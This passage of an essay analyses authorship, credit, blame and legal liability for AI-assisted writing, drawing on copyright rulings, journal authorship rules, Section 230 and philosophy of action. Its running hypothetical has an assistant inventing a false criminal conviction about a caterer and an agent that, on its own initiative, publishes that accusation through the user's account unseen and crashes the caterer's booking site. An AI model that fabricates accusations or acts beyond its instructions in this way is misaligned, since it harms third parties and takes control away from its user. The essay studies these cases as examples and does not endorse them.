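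The owl pitchers are better evidence of control than the number of Allen's attempts. Allen offers his 624 prompts as proof of creative work, while the Office treats them as a sign that he had to keep trying until the machine happened to produce something he liked. But photographers also take hundreds of frames and novelists write many drafts, and people who make repeated attempts may have a great deal of control or very little. The effort itself doesn't help Allen either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not earn copyright.

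Allen also argues that an author can adopt an accidental result as their own. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a judge remarked that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may keep the unintended variation and copyright it. The Office replies that the slip is still the engraver's own expression. Choosing a picture that something else made is more like choosing a shell on a beach, and Allen concedes that picking up a shell may not make someone its owner. The Office has the stronger argument, although it assumes that the picture was Midjourney's expression and not Allen's, which Allen disputes.

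The first limit on what the case can settle about today's assistants is technical. The Office's brief says that the case does not concern image models released since early 2025, which let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. Nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th, and at each stage he could only accept or reject a whole image. Someone who can tell an assistant to keep a paragraph, cut the next and reword the third has much more control than Allen had.

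The other limit is procedural. A judge reviews whether the Office's decision was arbitrary or contrary to law, based on the record the Office had, which does not contain Allen's prompts. The judge could therefore uphold the decision as reasonable on this evidence without holding that no set of prompts could ever be enough. The case was still pending on May 28, 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

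### Edits and arrangement

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that people who use AI to assist their creativity keep the copyright they would otherwise have. The Office denies copyright to material that is purely AI-generated or over which a human had too little control. It found that prompts alone do not give enough control with "current generally available technology", and it left whether a person contributed enough to be decided case by case.

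Human authors keep the copyright in their own work if it remains perceptible in an AI's output. They can also hold copyright in their creative changes to the output and in their arrangement of the material. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* lists this second point among the Copyright Office's conclusions.

Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and used Midjourney to make the pictures, entering what they described as hundreds or thousands of prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office decided that Kashtanova was not the author of the pictures but was the author of the text, and of the selection and arrangement of the pictures and text on each page. It replaced the original registration with one that covered those contributions.

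Allen also selected a picture, from many more than four. But Kashtanova's choices remain visible in the comic, in the order of the panels and the pairing of words with images, while Allen's choice left only the picture he picked. A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in 1997 in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, about a book whose publishers believed that celestial beings had dictated it. The court held that copyright does not protect the creations of divine beings, but that the people who selected and arranged the revelations had contributed enough for the book to qualify.

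### Causing the work to exist

Thaler also lost in India with the same picture, but the decision there was more favorable to him. India's Copyright Act defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes ...". In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), dated August 31, the Registrar refused to enter Thaler's AI system, which he now called DABUS, as the author, but found that Thaler himself had caused the work to be created.

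Thaler argued that he was not the author. He said that building and training DABUS made him only an "upstream" cause of the picture, and that DABUS was the immediate cause because it had determined the picture's final form without a prompt or any human intervention. Naming him as the author, he argued, would give him full credit for a picture he had not directly made and perhaps could not have made. He wanted the register to record accurately where the picture came from, but did not want DABUS to hold any rights.

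The Registrar replied that the statute does not distinguish upstream from immediate causes, and that the last step in making a work does not identify its author. Editors, typists and printers, for example, handle a book after its author has written it. The Registrar wrote, "Autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work", and counted everything Thaler had done towards this picture. He had designed and configured the system, trained it on photographs he had taken, chosen the sentences and thesaurus entries it learned from, written descriptions linking the words to the images, and started the process. DABUS had not chosen its own design, training or inputs, or decided that there should be a picture.

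He also found the picture original enough for copyright, even though no human had consciously determined its final form. A US official who thought nobody had controlled the expression would have refused copyright for that reason. In India, the picture can be original because of what the machine produced, and the law then assigns its authorship to a person.

The application still failed, because Thaler turned down an offer to replace DABUS with his own name. He would agree to be listed as author only if the register also recognised DABUS as the generator. Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India* points out that the Registrar left open whether someone could properly request a neutral note about how a work was made.

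The Registrar relied on *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), a US case about the film *Malcolm X*. Jefri Aalmuhammed had advised on the film's treatment of Islam and made substantial creative contributions, but the court held that he was not one of its authors. Drawing on *Sarony*, the court looked for the "inventive or master mind" behind the work. The Registrar took this to mean the person who conceived and supervised the work and had ultimate creative control over all of it, and concluded that Thaler fitted this description better than DABUS.

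Nanda and Subramanian (2026), in *Originality Without Authorship*, object that the Registrar treated the initiator of a work and its mastermind as the same person. The cases he cited depend on creative control over the expression, and someone can start a process without having that control. Their objection is convincing because Thaler said he did not know what the picture would look like, which is hard to reconcile with ultimate creative control. But the Registrar said he based his decision on the statute's wording, not the American test, so his conclusion about who caused the work could still be correct even if he misapplied *Aalmuhammed*.

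Thaler also filled roles that usually belong to different people. He developed the system, supplied its material and set it going, so the Registrar never had to choose between a developer and a user. The Registrar did warn that owning or designing a system does not by itself make someone the author of every output, because the person's acts must connect to the particular work. MLex, a regulatory news service, observes that businesses using somebody else's AI tool still have no clear answer about when prompting, selecting and editing amount to authorship.

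ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases, notes that British law has a similar rule. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines a computer-generated work as one with no human author, and treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation as the author. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government proposed removing copyright protection for such works unless people could show it was useful.

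The British rule can favour the developer over the user. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), an English judge treated the designer of a coin-operated pool game as the author of the images on the screen. The player's shots determined which images appeared, but the player had contributed no artistic skill or labour. A person who types one line into an assistant may not have contributed much more than the player, although the line does describe the particular text they want.

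### Two Chinese rulings on prompts

Courts can also apply a test close to the American one and find that prompts are enough for authorship. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court considered a picture of a young woman that a man had made with Stable Diffusion, another image generator. He had chosen the prompts and parameters, then adjusted both after seeing the results. The court held that the picture reflected his own aesthetic choices and that he was its author. The model could not be an author because it was not a person, and the developer was not an author because it had made a general tool and had no part in designing this picture.

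A court in Zhangjiagang reached the opposite result in a case over Midjourney images of a butterfly-shaped children's chair. The designer could not reproduce the images in court or provide records of how she had developed them, and the court found that she had contributed too little of her own to them.

The two results are compatible if copyright depends on how much of the picture the person determined and whether they can prove it. A record of prompts and revisions would then matter as much as the finished picture, which is one reason Allen's decision to keep his prompts secret was risky. The Beijing court and the US Copyright Office still disagree about how much credit to give for choosing prompts and settings, but neither treats the machine as the author.

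### Dana's three versions

The decisions offer three rival criteria for authorship. Under expressive control, the author is the person who determined the particular words. Under the causal criterion, the author is the person responsible for the work's existence, whoever or whatever chose the words. Under selection and arrangement, a person is the author of how they chose and ordered the material, but not of the material itself.

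| Criterion | Polishing version | Drafting version | Delegation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive control | Dana, for her own wording and structure that survive in the final text | Nobody, except for passages that Dana wrote or reworked | Nobody |
| Causing the work to exist | Dana | Probably Dana | Uncertain, since Dana started the process but did not ask for a post |
| Selection and arrangement | Dana, for the order of her material | Dana, for the newsletter issue if she chose and arranged its contents | Nobody |

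Dana has some claim to authorship of the polished newsletter under every criterion, because she wrote a complete draft. But if the assistant rewrites the whole sentence about the conviction, the expressive control criterion could leave the newsletter's most harmful sentence without an author, even though Dana made up the lie. Copyright covers the wording, which the assistant determined, but not the accusation itself, which is an idea.

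In the drafting version, the sentence about the conviction has no author under expressive control either. Dana's request for "a critical profile" is about as specific as the U.S. Copyright Office's example of a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. In that example, the machine would decide the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line. Expressive control gives the same result whether Dana invented the conviction or first heard of it from the assistant, because it was designed to allocate rights in wording, and the assistant chose the wording in both cases.

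Dana would have a better claim to the text in the drafting version if she had spent an hour telling the assistant to open with the kitchen, cut the second paragraph and end on a particular phrase. She would be closer to the man who directed the printers in *Andrien*, at least for the parts she specified. But the assistant might still have invented the conviction in a passage she never discussed, and she would not have controlled how that passage was expressed, however many instructions she gave about the rest.

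Under the Indian rule, the drafting profile is probably hers, because she wanted this profile of this caterer, asked for it and got it. The developer built a system that can write profiles of anyone, and the Registrar said that building such a system was not enough on its own. Her case is weaker than Thaler's, because she did not train the system or supply any of its material. Nanda and Subramanian prefer a stricter reading, under which she would also have to show that she controlled the expression. The causal criterion would then give much the same answer as expressive control.

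The causal criterion is hardest to apply to delegation. Dana started the process, and no other person did anything directed at this caterer. In India, however, the Registrar argued against DABUS partly on the ground that it had not decided that the picture should exist. Dana's agent did decide that there should be a post, because her vague instruction left that open. One could argue that she caused the agent to act without causing this work to be created, or that she did cause the work, because she gave the agent access to her publishing account and a public attack was an obvious way to carry out her instruction. The Indian order doesn't settle which argument is right.

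The British phrase about necessary arrangements could also cover the deployer and the developer. The post could not have appeared unless Dana had connected the agent to her account, the deployer had built the software through which it worked, and the developer had made the model. If the judge thought that Dana had done no more than the player of the pool game, *Nova* would support choosing the developer or the deployer. But the game's designer had created the images and the rules for combining them, while nobody at the developer had written anything about a caterer.

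The mastermind test gives the clearest answer about delegation. Dana did not superintend the post, because she saw none of it before it went out. The agent controlled all of it but is not a person. Under that test, the post therefore has no mastermind and no author.

### A work with no author

When US officials find that a machine determined the expression, they treat the material as having no copyright and do not register the machine as its author. In *Allen*, the U.S. Copyright Office denies that Allen authored the Midjourney image without claiming that Midjourney holds any rights in it. A text can therefore lack an author, and the assistant does not become the author of the post just because Dana did not write it. The 1965 formula can suggest otherwise because it offers a choice between a human who uses an instrument and a machine that conceives and executes the expression.

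Works without authors existed before AI. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a wildflower garden could not have copyright because it owed its form to the forces of nature. The artist who planned and planted it did not qualify as its author, but that did not make the flowers its authors. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), another appeals court held that a monkey that had taken pictures of itself could not sue under the Copyright Act, which refers to authors' spouses and heirs. British law goes further, and its rule for computer-generated works assumes that they have no human author. The person it names "shall be taken to be" the author, which assigns the rights without requiring that this person composed the work.

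For the same reason, the refusal to name an assistant as an author is poor evidence that it is a mere tool. The US court and the Indian Registrar both relied on legal status. An author must be able to own property, sign a transfer or leave rights to an heir, so a system that cannot do these things would not qualify, however much it had contributed. The monkey could not sue, even though it was at least a minimal agent. Aalmuhammed was a moral agent who contributed substantially to *Malcolm X*, but the court held that he was not one of its authors.

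## Whether losing credit for an output also removes blame

Under the US copyright test, the accusation in the drafting version has no author. Dana might conclude that she isn't responsible for it either, because authorship usually carries credit and blame together. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk 2025) describes authorship as a status that identifies where a work came from, allocates credit and blame for it, and supports claims to own it. Losing that status may therefore seem to remove Dana's blame along with her credit and any claim to ownership.

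### Why credit is harder to earn than blame

In 2023, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that people who use language models can lose the credit for an output and still take the blame. A person must make an effort, show some talent or give something up to deserve credit for a good outcome, but they can deserve blame for a bad outcome they never intended if they were reckless (knowingly took an unjustified risk) or negligent (failed to take reasonable care).

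An assistant lets people produce good text with little effort or talent, which reduces the credit they can claim but doesn't change the standard of care they must meet. If the assistant's profile of the caterer had been accurate and beautifully written, Dana would have deserved little praise for the prose, because she typed only one line to get it. But the profile was false, and she is to blame for printing it unchecked, even though she typed only that one line.

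Nyholm, who helped develop this argument, uses a Go match to illustrate how a person can lack credit for an output. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, with a DeepMind employee placing its stones on the board. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, concludes that this man deserves no particular praise for the wins because the strategy came from the program. A nurse who gave patients whatever doses a program recommended, without checking them, would likewise deserve little credit for the program's good recommendations. But if she gave a child an obviously fatal dose, nobody would accept the excuse that she had only carried out the program's recommendation.

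The two standards differ because we use praise and blame for different purposes. As Nyholm notes, praise usually requires something that sets a person apart. To be blamed, a person only has to fall below a standard we expect of everyone. For example, we don't praise a publisher for not printing false accusations, because we expect that of every publisher.

Dana's lack of effort is why she can't take credit for the prose, and it is also the carelessness the caterer blames her for. If she had spent the afternoon checking court records, she would have earned a little credit and avoided the blame.

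Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to create "achievement gaps" at work. People employed to supervise language models may have to answer for the errors, while few of the successes count as their own achievements. Klenk reaches the same conclusion about writers, who risk more blame and can expect less praise as they rely more on AI.

### Comparing the same act

One objection is that the argument compares credit for one act with blame for another. Dana loses credit for writing the profile but keeps the blame for publishing it. For the writing alone, she deserves neither praise for a well-turned sentence nor blame for inventing the conviction, but she could deserve praise or blame for publishing it. An editor who prints a true and important story that others were afraid to print deserves credit for publishing it, even if somebody else wrote every word.

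A second objection, drawing on Cao's *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), is that effort is the wrong measure of credit. A person can enter many prompts, regenerate repeatedly and choose the final version, yet stay mostly within the possibilities the system offers. Cao argues that authorship depends instead on whether a person's reasons shape the work as it develops. The person must be able to form, revise and reflect on those reasons, use them to change what happens next, and reject the system's direction. Cao regards this as necessary for authorship but not sufficient. On this account, an editor who spends five minutes with an assistant but replaces its angle with a better one may deserve more credit than someone who spends a day pressing "regenerate". If blame also depended on how far a person's reasons shaped the result, credit and blame would rise and fall together.

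Both objections improve the argument, but some asymmetry between credit and blame remains. Suppose Dana publishes the profile without checking it. If the conviction happens to be real, diners learn about a dirty kitchen but she deserves no credit for the report's accuracy, whereas if it is false, she is to blame for the inaccuracy. She did the same work for the same reasons in both cases. A person is negligent when their judgment should have shaped the outcome but didn't, so measuring how much it did shape the outcome cannot replace the standard of care.

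Dana's inference fails even if someone fully accepts the first objection. If authorship is about writing, showing that she did not write the accusation doesn't settle whether she should have published it. She does escape blame for making the accusation up. She is a liar in the polishing version and a careless publisher in the drafting version, and that difference is probably large. The asymmetry concerns how little it takes to deserve some blame, so it doesn't imply that every user deserves as much blame as if they had written the words themselves.

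### Authors who must be able to answer

Scientific journals also decide who counts as an author, but for a different reason than copyright officials do. Journal editors need someone to answer for a paper if its data turn out to be wrong.

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to contribute substantially to the research, draft the paper or review it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think a language model can arguably meet the first two requirements. Someone might also get it to state its approval, but the statement would not commit it to anything, and it cannot be accountable.

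The ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. Its *Use of AI by Authors* bars chatbots and other AI tools from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Humans are responsible for any submitted material that involved AI, and journals may treat undisclosed use as misconduct. According to the University of Göttingen's *AI Disclosure Policies by Major Journals* (2026), no major academic publisher let researchers list an AI system as an author as of March 2026.

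Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, applies this rule even to systems that can carry out research independently. Pennock argues that these systems don't qualify as authors because they cannot be morally responsible for their contributions. The scientists who use them must oversee them carefully, disclose what they did, and respond when colleagues or the public raise concerns.

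Journal editors thus conclude that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible. Dana reasons in the opposite direction, concluding that she is not responsible because she is not an author, and the ICMJE's rules show why that doesn't work. Suppose a scientist has an AI agent design a study, run it and write it up, and then submits the paper without reading it. She has neither drafted nor critically reviewed it, so she is not an author under the four criteria, and neither is anyone else. But the rules still make her one of the humans responsible for the submission. If not being an author removed that responsibility, she could reduce it by reading less.

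If Dana's newsletter adopted these criteria, she would be the author of the polished profile, and the assistant's language editing would go in the acknowledgments, as a human copy editor's would. In the drafting version, Dana approved the final text but neither wrote it nor reviewed it critically, so she would lose the byline, though she would remain responsible.

The responsibility in question is mainly answerability. The ICMJE asks authors to ensure that somebody investigates and resolves questions about the work, which an author can do without having been at fault. The rules are therefore good support for the claim that Dana owes the caterer an explanation, but weaker support for any particular amount of blame. They also can't prove that AI systems are incapable of responsibility, because the editors assumed this when they wrote them. Kaebnick, Rasmussen and colleagues, who include editors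 of bioethics journals, describe accountability as the usual argument for the ban on AI authorship.

Publishers have begun to distinguish uses of AI by how much human judgment they replace. Springer Nature's policy of September 10, 2026, treats language improvement as relatively low-risk and requires more oversight when AI suggests methods or helps interpret results (*Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*). It forbids researchers from using AI to generate a paper's conclusions. Under a similar policy, Dana's request for better prose would raise little concern, but a person would need to check the profile containing accusations that she requested.

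### Section 230 and the "content provider"

US internet law is one setting where liability does depend on who helped to create the content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post. Cistulli's *Generative AI Meets Section 230* traces the law to two conflicting rulings from the 1990s. One court declined to treat CompuServe as the publisher of defamatory content, while another treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated what its users wrote. A service could therefore increase its legal risk by trying to remove harmful posts, so Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to eliminate that risk.

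The law prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". It defines a content provider as any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If Dana posts a lie about the caterer on a forum, the caterer can sue Dana but generally not the forum. If the forum's staff helped her make up the lie, the forum is also a content provider and loses its protection. Dana remains a content provider because more than one party can be responsible "in part" for the same text.

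Almost every website helps its users create content, if only by giving them a box to type in. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to decide how much help could make a website legally responsible for that content. Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from a list of answers the kind of person they would live with. It then used the answers to decide which listings users could see. Two housing organizations sued, alleging illegal discrimination.

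The court held that a service helps to develop content, and so loses its immunity, if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by requiring answers about protected characteristics and using the answers to filter listings. The site kept its immunity for discriminatory remarks that some users wrote in an open box for additional comments, because it had not asked for them and the users had decided what to write.

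The comments box was a neutral tool, meaning one that people can use for lawful or unlawful purposes without the service steering them towards either. An ordinary search engine is also a neutral tool, so it does not help to develop the discrimination when someone searches for a "white roommate". A service can keep its protection even if it knows that some people misuse its tools.

The court also considered editing, in a passage that applies closely to Dana's assistant. A website operator who corrects a user's spelling or trims a message for length keeps immunity for anything unlawful in the message. But if a user writes that someone "did not steal the artwork" and the operator deletes "not", the operator has made an innocent message defamatory and can be sued for it. Whether an edit is a material contribution therefore depends less on how much of the text it changed than on whether it made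 the text unlawful.

Roommates.com eventually won its case in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing laws did not cover people's choice of roommates. Losing immunity only allows a claim to go ahead, and the service can still defeat it.

### Forrest, Bouck and AI-enhanced advertisements

The cases closest to Dana's involve scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Andrew Forrest, an Australian businessman, sued Meta over advertisements in which scammers faked his endorsement of cryptocurrency schemes. He alleged that Meta had known about such scams since 2019 and that its AI tools helped create the advertisements, according to Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). He said the scammers supplied basic material and Meta's automated systems produced the finished advertisements. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his allegation that Meta "drives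 and ultimately determines what the completed, paid-for ads will look like". In 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230 because Meta's role was a disputed question of fact.

*Bouck v. Meta* involved a "pump and dump", in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares at the inflated price. The investors clicked on advertisements that appeared to show well-known business people, such as Kevin O'Leary of the television programme *Shark Tank*, promoting a private investment group (Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026)). The investors alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images from an advertiser's message.

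On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. He imagined a scammer who asks Meta's tool for an advertisement promising astronomical weekly returns. The tool produces several, including one that begins "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promises steady income from a "proven system". The scammer provided the inspiration but did not write those words, and the judge concluded that "it was all Meta". If the allegations were true, Meta was a creator of the advertisements as well as their host.

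Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything offensive. According to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), the judge answered that Section 230 lets a service structure the information that users provide but does not protect it when it creates the information itself. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, find Meta's position more persuasive. They see no reason to treat a generative tool differently from older neutral tools, because it depends on what the user types and works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers.

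Their argument shows that Meta did not set out to help scammers, but it doesn't show that the tool added nothing unlawful. Like a search engine, Advantage+ Creative can work the same way whatever the user's purpose, but it can also produce a false statement that nobody had made before, whereas a search engine can return only what other people have written. It is harder to decide how much of the slogan in Judge Seeborg's example was new. The scammer had already asked for a promise of impossible returns, and much of the slogan repeats that promise in better language. The claim of a "proven system" is a more convincing example of material contribution because it adds a falsehood that the request did not contain.

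On the same day, the judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as investment advisers, brokers and other professionals whose endorsements the scammers had faked. They argued that Meta had helped to develop the advertisements by using algorithms to spread them. Judge Seeborg held that this was only facilitation, because the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and Meta's targeting tools were neutral. Under this ruling, spreading the advertisements did not make Meta one of their creators, although it must have done much of the damage.

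In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg also thought that even a quick look at the advertisements would have aroused suspicion. Meta responded that software, not a person, had reviewed them. The judge called this "confounding", since Meta had decided to leave the first review to software. In his blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Eric Goldman objects that the judge never explained when a machine's processing should count as a company's knowledge. That is a fair criticism of the ruling on knowledge, but we may not need to answer that question to assign blame. People at Meta chose automated review and could ask how often it missed obvious fraud, just as Dana in the delegation version chose an agent that could post without showing her the text.

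The investors' brief success ended in June, when Judge Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 federal law that blocks certain state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying securities. To get past Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta helped create the false statements. That made their suit a claim about Meta's own misrepresentations in a sale of securities, which the 1998 law blocks. In July, another judge in the same district applied this reasoning to two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*.

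Nobody has established at trial that Meta created a fraudulent advertisement. The March ruling accepted the investors' allegations as true to decide whether the case could continue, and it does not bind other courts. Baran and colleagues point out that the ruling could still matter a great deal if other courts follow it. A company that only contributes to someone else's false advertising generally has to know about it to be liable for aiding it, but a company that creates the advertising can be directly liable for some claims, including false advertising under federal law, without proof of knowledge or intent.

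The law is even less settled for chatbots. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) notes that courts have yet to decide whether Section 230 protects generative AI outputs. The law firm suggests that a service may keep its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts, as a California court held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), but may lose it when a chatbot combines users' information into its own advice or conclusion. Eric Goldman's blog gives *Bouck* a broader reading, under which Section 230 may not cover anything new that a model generates. On either reading, a conviction that a chatbot invents looks like the company's content.

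### Dana's assistant under the same test

In the polishing version, Dana supplied the false conviction. If the assistant only corrected her grammar and smoothed her sentences, it did what a website operator can do under *Roommates.com* without losing immunity, so the company offering the assistant has a good claim to immunity too. This would be true even if the assistant rewrote every sentence, leaving Dana with a weak claim to copyright in the wording.

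*Forrest* slightly weakens the company's position. Judge Seeborg read it as holding that Meta could lose immunity merely by optimizing an advertisement's appearance to attract more engagement. A caterer's lawyer could argue that livelier prose attracted more readers to the false claim. But the reasoning fits fraud better than defamation, because making a fraudulent advertisement more persuasive contributes to the fraud, while a false report of a conviction is defamatory even in dull prose.

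The company would be more to blame if the assistant changed what Dana meant. Suppose her draft correctly said that prosecutors had charged the caterer, and the assistant changed "charged" to "convicted" because it sounded stronger. The edit might affect only one word in a thousand, but it would make a true statement false.

In the drafting version, the company is in a weaker position than Meta was in *Bouck*. The scammers wanted a fraudulent advertisement and told Meta's tool what to promise. Dana asked for a critical profile, which is lawful, and the model added the false claim of a conviction without her asking for it. A court that followed Judge Seeborg would probably treat the company as a creator of that sentence. The caterer would still have to prove the elements of defamation, but the securities law that ended *Bouck* would not apply.

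Dana could try to invoke Section 230 herself, since it protects any "provider or user" of an online service. She could argue that the statement about the conviction was information provided by another, the company whose model generated it. Her original inference has some legal force only here, because she would escape liability on the ground that somebody else had created the content. The argument is hopeless in the polishing version but arguable in the drafting version. Even there, she commissioned the profile and published it as her own newsletter, so a court could well find that she had developed it "in part". If she won, the caterer could still reasonably blame her for not checking.

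The test exposes the company to liability as a contributor. Judge Seeborg attributed the slogans to Meta and did not consider whether Advantage+ Creative was a contributor in its own right, because the statute applies to a "person or entity" that someone can sue. A company can therefore co-create a harmful text through an assistant that is only its instrument. The Beijing court in the Stable Diffusion case did not treat the developer as the picture's author, but under *Bouck* a company can still be a creator of the sentence about the conviction even if it has never heard of the caterer.

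## Whether the assistant's output is the user's own act

In *Bouck*, the judge treated Meta as the creator of slogans that its software had composed. We ordinarily attribute to people what happens through their instruments, too. If someone fires a rifle at a man and the bullet kills him, we say the shooter killed him. But Dana's agent, unlike a bullet, chose what to write about the caterer. We need to know whether publishing the false claim was Dana's own act or only something that happened after she had acted.

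### One act, many descriptions

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an action is something a person does that is "intentional under some description". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many others agree that action and intention are conceptually tied.

In one of Davidson's examples, a man empties his cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee. He did not mean to spill coffee, but spilling it is his action because it is the same event as emptying the cup, which he meant to do. If somebody jogs his elbow and the coffee spills, the spill is not his action. In another example, an officer torpedoes and sinks a ship he thinks is the *Tirpitz*. The ship is the *Bismarck*, so he has sunk the *Bismarck*, though not intentionally.

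In the drafting version, Dana is in the officer's position. She meant to publish a critical profile, and publishing that profile was the same event as publishing a false accusation. She therefore published the accusation, even though she did not know it was false. Her ignorance may excuse her, but it does not make the publication someone else's act.

A description of an action can also include its consequences. If a man moves his finger, which pulls a trigger, fires a gun and kills someone, we can say that he moved his finger, that he fired the gun or that he killed a person. Joel Feinberg called this the "accordion effect", because we can squeeze the description down to the finger movement or stretch it to include the death. Davidson agreed about the effect but thought that only the description stretches, while the action stays the same. When a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his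 ear, she has nothing left to do once her hand has moved. On his view, her killing the king and her moving her hand are the same action.

The accordion effect, by which the description of an act can expand to include its consequences, applies easily in the version where the assistant polishes Dana's writing. Dana clicked a button, published the newsletter, lied to her readers and cost the caterer $60,000, and these are all descriptions of one act. The assistant's improvement to the prose is a detail of how she did it.

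The delegation version is harder, because the agent's choices come between Dana's instruction and the loss. In a footnote, Davidson considered a similar case in which Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford dead, and Smith shoots intentionally. We would not say that Jones shot Clifford, but we might or might not say that Jones killed him. Verbs that name the means, such as "shot", seem to apply only to the person who used those means, while verbs that name only the result, such as "killed", can sometimes also apply to someone who caused that person to act. If that is right, Dana did not write the post, but she may still have cost the caterer $60,000.

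Davidson's comparison works less well if the AI is not enough of an agent to take Smith's place in it. When a batter hits a ball through a window, we say that the batter broke the window, but not that the bat did. We do say that the ball broke it, meaning only that its motion caused the breakage. "The AI defamed the caterer" might be true in the same causal sense. The accordion effect would then extend through the AI as it does through a bat, and Dana would have done everything the AI brought about.

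So we can't use the accordion effect to find out whether the agent's choices interrupt Dana's act, because we have to know what kind of thing the agent is before we know how broadly we can describe the act. The effect also covers too much to settle responsibility. The engineers intentionally trained the model, and without their work the caterer would have kept the customers, but few people would blame the engineers for that reason alone.

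### Getting the right result in the wrong way

A person can intend a result and cause it without bringing it about intentionally. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The man wanted the death and caused it, but he does not seem to have killed his victim intentionally.

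David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about by roughly the route the person had in mind. The gunman's case fails this condition because he planned to kill with a bullet, not by setting off a stampede of pigs. Davidson thought the condition might rule out cases where something strange happens in the outside world, but not cases where it happens inside the person. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire to save himself and his belief that letting go would do so cause the movement they would have justified, but he never chooses to let go.

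Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil defends that pessimism, arguing that any attempt to specify the right sort of causal history is hopeless.

The delegation version is easier to judge if Dana has a definite plan. Suppose she wants the caterer to lose customers and expects the agent to collect genuine bad reviews and post them. While looking for reviews, the agent sends so many requests to the caterer's booking site that the site crashes, and customers who can't get through go elsewhere. As in the wild pigs case, Dana got what she wanted but didn't bring it about intentionally.

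Now suppose that the agent finds no bad reviews and posts an invented conviction. Events followed her plan closely if she planned for the agent to publish something damaging, but not if she planned for it to publish true complaints. Armstrong's "roughly" doesn't specify how detailed our description of the plan should be, and the answer often depends on that detail when an assistant chooses the means.

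In the actual delegation version, Dana said only to "deal with" the caterer, so she had hardly any plan for events to depart from. Nobody intends a means that has never crossed their mind, so her vagueness does not show that she intended whatever the agent did. Unless she meant "by any method, including lies", she did not intentionally publish a false report. But if she wanted the caterer to suffer, she may have harmed the caterer intentionally, like someone who hires a thug and leaves the details to him.

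A user who says "I never meant it to happen like that" is denying an intention. The man whose shot stampeded the pigs could say the same, but he still caused a death by shooting at someone. The deviant route from shot to death shows only that he did not kill intentionally.

The climber example has a counterpart too. Suppose the agent shows Dana the accusation with an "approve" button. She is tempted to press it, and the temptation horrifies her so much that her hand shakes and hits the button. The log would record an approval, just as it would if she had decided to publish.

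### Guiding what happens

Harry Frankfurt thought that what makes a movement an action is what happens while it is under way, not what caused it. Any causes a theorist picks, he argued, could also produce a mere bodily movement, as they do in the climber's case. In a passage that Carter quotes, he calls behaviour purposive when its course is "subject to adjustments" that compensate for interference. An action is a purposive movement that the agent guides. The widening of a person's pupils as the light fades is purposive, but it isn't an action because the person doesn't guide it.

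Guidance does not require constant effort. Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but still guides the car because he is ready to intervene and in a position to do so more or less effectively. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that we should stop trying to defend causal theories against deviant causal chains and instead base an account of action on this idea of control.

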